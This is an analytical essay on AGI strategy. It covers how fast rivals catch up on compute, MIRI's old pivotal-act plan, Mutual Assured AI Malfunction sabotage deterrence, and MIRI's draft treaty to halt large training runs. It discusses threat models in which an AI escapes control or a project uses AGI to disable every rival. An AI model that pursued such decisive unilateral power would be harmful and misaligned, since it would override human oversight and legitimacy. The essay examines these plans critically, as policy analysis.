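Better methods and data let later developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a poorer rival can eventually match a rich leader. Estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper linked to Epoch AI. It measures how much developers could reduce data and model size between 2012 and 2023 while still predicting text equally well. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by test score and tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach each score. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

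A rival with a fixed amount of computing power, a tenth or a hundredth of what the leader used, catches up when the amount needed to match the leader falls to the rival's supply. If the amount needed falls *r*-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in ln 10 / ln *r* years.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Catch-up with a tenth | Catch-up with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
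| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

Whether the plan works against such a rival depends on which estimate is right. A project that needs 15 months has plenty of time at threefold a year, just enough at sixfold, and five months too little at 16-fold.

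Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled, because they wanted to know how much the most capable models gain from better methods. The MIRI author included them to measure how quickly others catch up, since followers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Followers also know that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate matters more to a project worried about its rivals. The 3× figure also excludes post-training, the later stage of training that produced reasoning models.

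Thin data explains much of the rest. Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training computation, *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated that *b* rises by 0.297 a year and *k* is 0.168, so the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But they had to estimate *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and their full range is 1× to 50×.

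The MIRI method has the same problem, since each of its lines passes through only a few models, and the rates for single score levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation. The author reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× and an average of 44×. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that 3× was too low, but still thought the method exaggerates catch-up, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests.

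The author and the critic ended up fairly close. Asked in effect how much less computation it would take to match a particular 2025 DeepSeek model a year later, the author predicted about 20 times less and the critic about 13 times less. Epoch AI's best guess is similar, at 10 times less, with a range of 2 to 50. For catch-up, 10 to 20 times less seems a reasonable estimate, though 5 or 40 would not be surprising.

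*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources agree on roughly 3× to 4× a year. This agreement is weaker support for the low figure than it seems, because one source measures the cost of running models and another is a guess by Amodei. Raw prices for running a model of fixed ability have fallen much faster, by 9× to 900× a year, because they also reflect cheaper hardware, competition, and developers' willingness to spend more on training a model that costs less to use.

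Falling computation requirements also affect any pivotal act that works by controlling chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines the 3× yearly fall in those requirements with hardware that gives about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, and concludes that inspectors would have to watch more and more computing power. At those rates, the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about 900-fold in five years.

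Part of the gap between the frontier and catch-up rates exists because the leader helps followers by publishing, selling access and announcing results. A closed project could deny them some of that help. It would do less to slow the few companies that already have about as much computing power as the leader, because they don't have to wait for the computing requirement to fall. They need only the missing idea, and they may already be working on it.

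## Carrying out the act when rivals have similar systems

If secrecy fails, or a rival with as many chips finds the missing idea independently, several developers might have comparable AGI systems within weeks of one another. A careful project would still have to keep every other developer, including those who have not started yet, from building a catastrophic AGI. MIRI's 2017 chain required a technology that could do this but did not name one. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that any such technology would have to be very powerful, and his reasons also create a problem for the plan when rivals have similar systems.

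### The case against weak acts

A system that doesn't have to do anything is easy to make harmless. Yudkowsky's example was a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thought proposals to use AI only for some safe purpose nearly always fail, either because the purpose requires a dangerous level of ability or because achieving it doesn't stop later developers from building something stronger.

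He concluded that somebody has to use an AGI for one very large task while few actors have one. He then argued that a weak system could not do that task:

1. The developers who need stopping don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.
2. If human effort were enough, people could therefore do it now, and they can't.
3. The AI must be able to do things that its builders could not work out for themselves.
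4. A system with that much ability isn't safe merely because it is weak.

Yudkowsky compared such an AGI to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its design keeps working. The builders also could not rehearse the act. Developers can often let a system fail millions of times in a cheap and safe setting, but people would notice a thousand failed attempts to shut down rivals.

Step 2 is too strong as stated, because some jobs are beyond people only for lack of time. A job that takes 1,000 years of skilled work would take a team of 50 people 20 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could finish it in about five weeks if they could divide the work, though no single copy would do anything a person couldn't. Whether so many copies working together would still be harmless depends on how well their builders could supervise them. A rival with a similar model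 could also run 10,000 copies.

Other actions are impossible only because people don't agree to take them. Governments already have the police and inspectors to close every large data centre, but they lack the will. A weak AI might help change that, for example by making the danger obvious or helping countries negotiate. Yudkowsky was scornful of such ideas and thought that using a chatbot to improve public debate would not stop one reckless laboratory.

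Another sceptic in the 2022 debate pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite many frightening demonstrations. About a year later, the sceptic conceded that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI development, though a ban still looked unlikely. This is modest evidence that opinion can change, but it hardly shows that opinion will change in time.

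Gradual progress in AI does not ensure that useful abilities will arrive before dangerous ones, though some people expect it to. If systems become dangerous two years before they can end the risk period, there will be two years of dangerous systems that can't yet help, however smooth the progress. One participant in the debate said that the best reply to Yudkowsky would be to name an act that an AI could perform before it became dangerous, but that people had looked for one without success.

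A weak act is more plausible if it only has to delay rivals rather than stop them permanently. If each measure delays rivals by six months and the next takes four months to prepare, a project gains two months every time and can keep delaying them indefinitely. If each takes eight months to prepare, a project that starts with a one-year lead loses it after six measures. Repeated delays therefore suit a slow takeoff better than a fast one, and they get harder as developers need less computation to build the same system.

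In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of that team commented anonymously on Yudkowsky's case and were divided over whether weak pivotal acts exist. In three of the four written comments, members agreed that none do, but each time with a condition, such as defining a pivotal act as a sudden, powerful move or setting the bar at preventing any other AGI. In the fourth, a member thought there might be technical solutions that don't need a highly capable general agent. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, opposes pivotal acts by one company, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts as correct.

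Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing when one project has to impose the act on unwilling rivals, and much less convincing if the rivals could come to want the same result. Critch and most of the DeepMind team agree with Yudkowsky that the danger has to end, but disagree with him about whether a few people have to end it by force.

### One authority with a veto

In 2017, Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be no match for an unrestricted superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep preventing anyone from creating one for as long as the danger lasted.

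Catching every attempt by a rival requires very good surveillance. If monitors have a 99 percent chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they catch all of 100 independent attempts is only 37 percent. If they have a 99.9 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 100 is 90 percent.

Yudkowsky did not expect the first AGI to be able to monitor other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them free to do useful, limited work, because its own operators would barely be able to run it safely. He thought monitoring would take so much effort that running any extra tasks on the original system would be simpler and safer. All superhuman science and engineering would then go through one group, which could refuse it. Even if other people could use AGI under close supervision, he expected a central authority to be able to stop anyone from doing something that might destroy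 the world.

This veto would cover far more than weapons. Its holders could forbid people to run human minds as software, enhance human intelligence or build a better AGI. Yudkowsky thought that if they did, humanity might permanently lose most of the value of its future, so he cared a great deal whether the project's command was committed to the common good.

A veto has little effect if its holder can't enforce it, and a second project with its own AGI can refuse inspection. The careful project may also be the weaker one, even with the same chips and ideas, because it has accepted a less capable system in order to keep it understandable.

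### When the rival is weeks behind

Yudkowsky first argues that people can't stop their rivals unaided because the two sides are about equally capable. If both sides have similar AGI systems, they are about equally capable again, so a project would need something better than its rivals' systems to overcome them.

When two projects are equal, a pivotal act fails if defence is easier than attack. If attack is much easier, one project could disable the other by moving first. But the other could do the same, so each has a reason to strike before its safety work is complete.

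A project that doesn't carry out the act immediately needs time for safety work and for the act itself (*S* + *A* in the earlier condition), while a reckless rival needs neither. In 2022, one forum commenter described an extreme case in which an AI tells its builders that it could take over the world instantly, and that a second project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. If the builders did nothing, they would die the next day. They could stage a spectacular demonstration and ask governments to regulate AI, but a day is too short for the political process. The commenter would have considered only a quiet cyberattack on the other AI or an immediate takeover. So a one-day lead can be enough if takeoff is almost instantaneous, although it leaves no time to consult anybody. In a slower takeoff, one day would give the leader almost no advantage.

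More realistic cases call for a judgement about when to act. Scott Alexander suggested in the same debate that a project should compare the risk of using its own system now with the risk that somebody else causes a catastrophe while it waits. Let *q* be the chance that its system fails disastrously if it acts now, *q′* the lower chance after more safety work, and *r* the chance that a rival destroys the world in the meantime. Acting now is better if

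*q* < *r* + (1 − *r*)*q′*

Having more rivals can make it rational for a project to use a riskier system. For example, a system might have a 30 percent chance of causing disaster if used now and a 10 percent chance after six more months of work. If the project has one rival with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in those six months, the total risk of waiting is 19 percent, so it should wait. With three such rivals, the total is 34 percent, so it should act now.

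Alexander asked whether there was any reason to think that teams would be systematically biased in this calculation. There are at least two. First, a team knows its own precautions in detail but a rival's mostly from rumour, so it may well overrate the danger from the rival. If the project with one rival puts that rival's risk at 25 percent when it is really 10, it will act now when it should have waited. Second, when several projects could act, the one that does is likely to be the one most confident in its own system, and that confidence may be mistaken. Suppose five projects all have unsafe systems and each has an independent 15 percent chance of wrongly believing its own is safe. The chance that at least one acts on the mistake is 56 percent.

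Two projects may also each believe that their own system is aligned. If both are right, each may still try to disable the other because neither can check the other's system. If only one is right, outsiders can't tell which to support. Better ways of proving that a system is safe would help, but the adequate project Yudkowsky describes could show an inspector little without revealing the ideas it tries to keep secret.

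### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments may intervene before companies settle the matter among themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a framework called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper models this on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

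*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same kind of regime and suggests that it may come about by default. States might fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage or lose control of its AI. They could start by launching cyberattacks and corrupting models, then escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade governments to keep their own developers from doing anything provocative.

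Sabotage by rivals is a serious obstacle for a pivotal-act project. From outside, preparing to stop every other AGI project looks much like preparing to dominate the world, and good intentions are hard to verify. Sabotage could erase a careful project's lead. If the project is six months ahead and an attack sets it back a year, it is then six months behind, unless its rivals suffer similar attacks.

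The scheme depends on states being able to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025.
- Progress may come too fast for spies to recognise it and for governments to respond.
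- At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at many sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so it can itself provoke a confrontation.

A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a real breakthrough. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. For example, if there were a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival was close to superintelligence, and spies detected 90 percent of real cases but raised a false alarm in 5 percent of other years, only about 27 percent of their alarms would be real.

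Arnold also described how fear might lead to a first strike. Each government knows the other may attack if it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack first.

Poor visibility would make a secret pivotal-act project easier to hide, but the project also has to watch its rivals. If it can't tell how close they are, it doesn't know how much time it has, and after the act it can't be sure it has stopped them all.

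Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable with those that states would face under MAIM.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Rival AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line to respond to | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack |
| Visibility | States see missiles coming in time | Developers might hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge its abilities |
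| Known attacker | Usually obvious | An AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to retaliate survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| Retaliation works | Very likely | Developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere |
| Control of the technology | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not yet accepted any |

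Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that states would carry out their threats. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than start a nuclear war over a data centre. The United States could also protect its data centres, keep its progress unclear and threaten massive retaliation, although Wildeford and Delaney called this strategy risky.

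Defenders of MAIM have answered some of these objections. In a reply under the article, one of them proposed that states should not be allowed to run thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. This research would probably take months, which would give rivals time to detect and disrupt it. Another defender argued that the gap in capability between states is what matters, so stealing a rival's model weights could also work as sabotage by narrowing that gap. On that view, poor security at the leading company might even make war less likely, though it would ruin the secrecy that Yudkowsky wanted.

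In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea against the wider criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to threaten their survival, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. That is a reasonable case for agreeing on rules in advance, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. The critics may be right that a government would be unsure whether to act, but a lone project could not count on that hesitation and would have to plan for sabotage.

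### After the act

A project that disabled every rival would have to prevent them from starting again. In the 2022 debate, a critic asked what the team was supposed to do after destroying the world's AI chips, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. A supporter of the general idea agreed that destroying the chips would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones.

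He offered rough possibilities, such as an AI that ran an extremely persuasive propaganda campaign, or tiny machines that kept destroying chips and did little else. The critic thought engineers would design computers the machines didn't recognise. In his view, any real pivotal act would require the team to become an AGI-backed world government or win over the existing governments.

This is a difficult objection for a plan built around minimal AGI. The system might need only narrow skills to do the initial damage, but it would need much broader ability to hold off armies, detect hidden factories and deal with governments. Developing that ability adds to the time the project needs before it can act, so a project that considered only the first day would underestimate *S*.

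Research could continue even if hardware production stopped. If methods improved only threefold a year, developers could match an old system after five years with about 1/240 of the computation, so a small hidden cluster could become dangerous while the rest of the world obeyed the ban. Progress would probably be slower, though, with few chips available for experiments.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues for a moratorium based on a US-China treaty, and estimates that enforcing it worldwide would take years rather than days. That time would let other countries join, which would make the ban more legitimate and put pressure on those that refused. Governments could also recheck apparent violations before using force. A project acting alone, with a rival days behind, would have to impose its ban before seeking support.

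Members of the winning project might also put pressure on one another. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* deliberately assumes that a pivotal-act project has almost everything it could want. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI, which runs their minds as software, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from all outside projects. They have unlimited time to decide what kind of sovereign AI, if any, should shape the future. A majority can vote to launch one, and can also take away other members' votes.

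Then the most recently enhanced members discover that the enhancement has changed their values. They may be disenfranchised if the others find out, so they have a reason to get a sovereign AI launched quickly. They are also probably the most persuasive people in the group. They push for a popular design that nobody has examined thoroughly and that may have a disastrous flaw.

Such flaws can go unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky proposed a sovereign AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One version of this proposal turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

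The same pressure could arise among ordinary voters. For instance, if launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority, and support for one design is at 70 percent and falling by a point a year, its supporters have a little over three years to launch it. They may prefer to launch it untested rather than see someone else's design launched later.

The scenario is deliberately detailed, so it is unlikely to happen exactly as described, but it shows that removing outside competitors doesn't guarantee time for reflection. The group could reduce the pressure by having the limited AI block any launch for a fixed period, but it would have to agree on that rule before anyone had a reason to oppose it. Rival companies that had joined forces to carry out the act would probably find it harder to agree than a single company would.

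### Who would have the right to do it

Many people object to pivotal acts because they think no small group should have so much control over the future. One of the DeepMind commentators thought the idea of a few people saving the world was nearly backwards. In the commentator's view, a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while most people would prefer limited systems that are still very useful. The legitimate course would be for the majority to stop the group.

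Soares answered the general objection in a forum essay. He said a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since none exists, the job falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. He didn't think a committee would design the outcome well, but he agreed that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. As in MIRI's 2017 chain, the group would end the emergency and leave the larger questions to a slower process with room for moral progress. To show why that room matters, he asked readers to imagine the ancient Romans fixing their own morality for all time.

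Soares was fairly optimistic about the handover because he thought people solve hard problems when they have time, and many indirect ways of passing on the decision seemed possible. He also expected that anyone competent enough to align an AGI would probably be wise enough not to keep the power, and said that the serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to avoid imposing their own views. He argued that most people would do worse, even by their own standards, if they made their present morals permanent.

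His distinction between ending an emergency and deciding the future is good, but Yudkowsky's veto makes it hard to maintain. The group that prevents dangerous uses of AGI would also decide which uses are dangerous and how long its control is necessary. Skill in alignment is weak evidence that a person will give up power. Even if the researchers are sincere, a board or government might overrule them.

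A vote would not solve everything, however. Yudkowsky worried about a future in which almost all thinking beings are software and have no rights because people on Earth once decided they were not real persons. He rejected appeals to democracy that leave most of those affected unable to vote. One reader who strongly agreed with Soares raised another difficulty, that leaving the future open also leaves open the possibility of torture.

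Soares's reply is weakest when several projects have similar AGI systems. He wrote as though one group would happen to be in a position to act, but in this case several would be. He said it should not matter who carries out the act if they do it properly. A project that trusted its rivals to do so could stand aside for them, but rivals with that much trust could probably also agree to stop together, and then nobody would have to carry out the act alone.

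## How the plan's authors changed course

Between 2020 and 2024, MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own alignment research, and then in anyone finishing such research in time. They had wanted to help a careful project build AGI first, but ended up asking governments to stop all AGI projects.

### The research programme fails

MIRI had taken on step 8 of its chain, steering researchers towards kinds of AGI that people could understand. In 2017 it began new, engineering-heavy alignment projects and kept most of the results secret. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI (2024) described the next two years as a search for better plans. It continued some research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up opinions it had not published before.

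Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo and his 2022 argument against weak pivotal acts both come from this period. Late in 2021 he wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". The best he could suggest was to prepare for a miracle, meaning a development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong.

In May 2022 MIRI published Yudkowsky's description of an adequate project, four and a half years after he wrote it. Staff had wanted to release it for years but never produced a revision they liked, so they published the original with repeated reminders that it dated from 2017. They had become less sure which course was best and therefore saw more value in candid discussion. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write because they were no longer focused on alignment research.

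Under the published document, a member of MIRI's staff explained that the research had failed because progress was too slow given how soon Yudkowsky and Soares expected AGI, though it had produced results and some of it was still going on. The staff member still thought direct work on alignment was the most useful thing the world could be doing, preferably with hundreds of people trying hundreds of approaches.

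### Asking governments to stop

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI changed its priorities the same year, putting policy and communication ahead of research, and announced the change in January 2024.

MIRI now wanted the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

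Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, recorded her disagreement in the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public argument. She also had more hope of persuading decision-makers at AI companies than of getting substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has imposed the halt that MIRI asked for, so her doubts about the timetable seem justified.

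Yudkowsky and Soares had also changed their minds about who should solve alignment. They now thought humanity should not attempt it at its present level of intelligence. People should first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them (running them as software), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Arbital had listed uploading as a pivotal act, but under the newer plan people would have to work out how to do it without an AGI.

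In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superintelligence would cause human extinction if its builders used methods and knowledge anything like today's. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether the winner of the race is conscientious or has a two-year lead. Their claim does not cover a project that understands its system far better than anyone does now, as step 7b of the 2017 chain required.

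### A treaty to halt training

Two months after the book appeared, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of the kind of treaty that MIRI wanted. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

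Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits how much computation developers can use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

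These limits are far below what the leading companies use. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about 66 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. The last rule covers models whose weights are already public. Governments can't recall those models, but they can prevent large improvements to them.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. On assumptions the drafters call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the ban.

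This is true only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after two years 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at today's limit in 81 days. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, they could do it in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or reduce the computation needed to train them, and work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

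### Checking and enforcement

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare their chip clusters. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some of the declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't verify how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

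The research ban is harder to check. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. On their assumptions, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but would need about two years to repeat GPT-5's training. If the research ban works, the low limit gives inspectors time to find a hidden project before it reaches even the 2025 frontier.

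A government accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. If the two leading powers agreed to an inspection, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Punishment would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips and destroying its data centre by military force.

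The attacking state would have to state publicly its targets and when it would stop, and could not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack if it tried to build ASI.

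Destroying a rival's data centre is close to what a pivotal-act project would have had to do. The treaty would have governments do this with existing weapons, after warnings and under published rules, though Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing.

### Few powers and few chip makers

The treaty needs a few important actors, but not a leading project. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, because a small council can change the rules quickly. More countries could join later.

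The supply of chips would also have to stay concentrated. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Skilled people are also fairly scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite a common belief that only hundreds are critical.

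Two companies releasing similar models in the same week would have been very bad news for the 2017 plan, but it matters little for the treaty as long as both companies buy their chips from the same few suppliers. Chip production can become less concentrated, though, just as a leading project can lose its lead. China already has an emerging chip industry, and each year of delay puts more chips into the world.

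Another difficulty is that inspections require the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own spies and could take Protective Actions, which the council reviews only afterwards. Enforcement between these two countries, which matter most, would therefore depend on the mutual threat of sabotage, though each would have much better information about the other's data centres.

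The plan also still involves a lead, in the form of breakout time, which is how long a cheat would need to build ASI once it started. The others would have to notice and act within that time. If a government expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips, then on the drafters' assumptions it could repeat GPT-5's training in about eight days, hardly longer than the treaty's procedure for disputes and inspections. Nobody knows how many operations ASI would take, but if it took 10²⁸, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same site would need more than three years.

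Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which could raise breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

The treaty's drafters also assumed that the models in use in August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's work, a treaty signed today would also have to control how people use existing models, which the drafters expected to require much more invasive monitoring.

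### MIRI's view of a national project

Before the treaty draft, two members of the same team wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
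| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are broad judgements by people who favour the first scenario. That scenario's "low" rating for war also applies to a world in which the great powers have already agreed to stop, and it may understate the risk of war when they enforce the halt on an unwilling country.

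The national project is the closest of the four to MIRI's old plan. One government pulls ahead, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to stop everyone else. The paper lists seven ways for this to fail:

- the American lead is too small;
- dangerous abilities spread to others;
- the project starts a war;
- hardware or software limits stop progress;
- the AI is misaligned;
- the AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage;
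- leaders abuse their power, or can't get political support for what is needed.

The project has to avoid all seven failures. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of success would be 48 percent, and at 80 percent each it would be 21 percent. But the failures are linked, since a longer lead would allow more time for alignment but might also make other countries more likely to attack.

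The ratings for loss of control matter most here because the old plan was meant to remove that danger. MIRI's team rated the risk "high" for both a single national project and today's competing companies. They expected a national project to race against China and hand AI research to AI systems before anyone could control them, so merging the American companies would not make the outcome safe.

Part of the old plan survives in their advice to a government that goes ahead anyway. They thought the project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic ability instead of building superintelligence first and looking for a use afterwards, because its AI could then be less capable. This is very close to the idea of minimal aligned AGI. They also suggested that a project that found its own strategy too dangerous could switch to developing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

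### How much the missing leader mattered

MIRI gave two main reasons for changing course in 2023. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and people had responded better to its public arguments than it expected.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff, who now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in methods. In a poll that autumn, its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. Meanwhile, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. US senators were asking experts to estimate the chance of disaster.

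The loss of a clear leader is not among these reasons, and the dates make it unlikely to have been the main cause. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, while GPT-4 was unmatched on Epoch AI's index, and announced the change about two months before Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. However, MIRI could not have known how long GPT-4's lead would last, and Yudkowsky had believed for years that OpenAI's founding had ruined the chance of a quiet, careful leader.

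In the discussion under the announcement, a member of MIRI's staff said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time. This suggests that doubt about solving alignment in time was the main reason for the change of course.

The time the plan needs leads to the same conclusion. In 2017 Yudkowsky put the minimum time for the safety work at a year, whereas Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might be too short. The two periods start at different points, since the 2017 figure assumes a project that has already prepared well. But if the safety work takes more than five years, a project would fail whether its lead was two years or three weeks.

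Close competition did influence what MIRI proposed instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. If one company had been ten years ahead, MIRI could have concentrated on persuading that company to stop, but with so many competitors close behind, a halt has to cover everyone.

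MIRI's pessimism about alignment may be excessive. One reader of the announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed it was unnecessary. The failure of a few similar approaches is fairly weak evidence that alignment will take decades, though it is better evidence that nobody can promise to solve it within a lead of a few months.

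### Whether the old plan was a mistake

Wei Dai had been arguing against MIRI's strategy since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) claimed that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even setting aside what people later learned about how hard alignment is. At that time MIRI still hoped to create a sovereign "Friendly AI". One commenter recalled that MIRI switched to aiming for a more limited, task-directed AI around 2016.

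Dai mainly argued that a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough to recognise this, because it would never launch its AI, and reckless if the team launched anyway. He also objected that the plan would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with, and that it relied on MIRI's controversial answers to philosophical questions.

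Dai also blamed the plan for encouraging competitors. Shane Legg learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky had introduced the company to the investor Peter Thiel. One respondent thought Dai was confusing MIRI's intention to build an AI with Yudkowsky's publicity for AGI. In the respondent's view, the intention probably had little effect on DeepMind, whose founders more likely expected MIRI to fail. The publicity may have sped up the race, but it also helped create the field of alignment, and Dai himself had asked in 2004 for more publicity about the danger. The distinction is fair, but it is a weak defense of the plan, because the publicity still helped create the rivals that made a lead harder to get.

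The same respondent said that MIRI's supporters had always regarded the plan as very bad and every alternative as worse, so listing its faults was not enough to reject it. Dai preferred to delay AI while increasing the number of exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection. The respondent doubted this would help, because today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Yudkowsky and Soares now favour something close to Dai's alternative.

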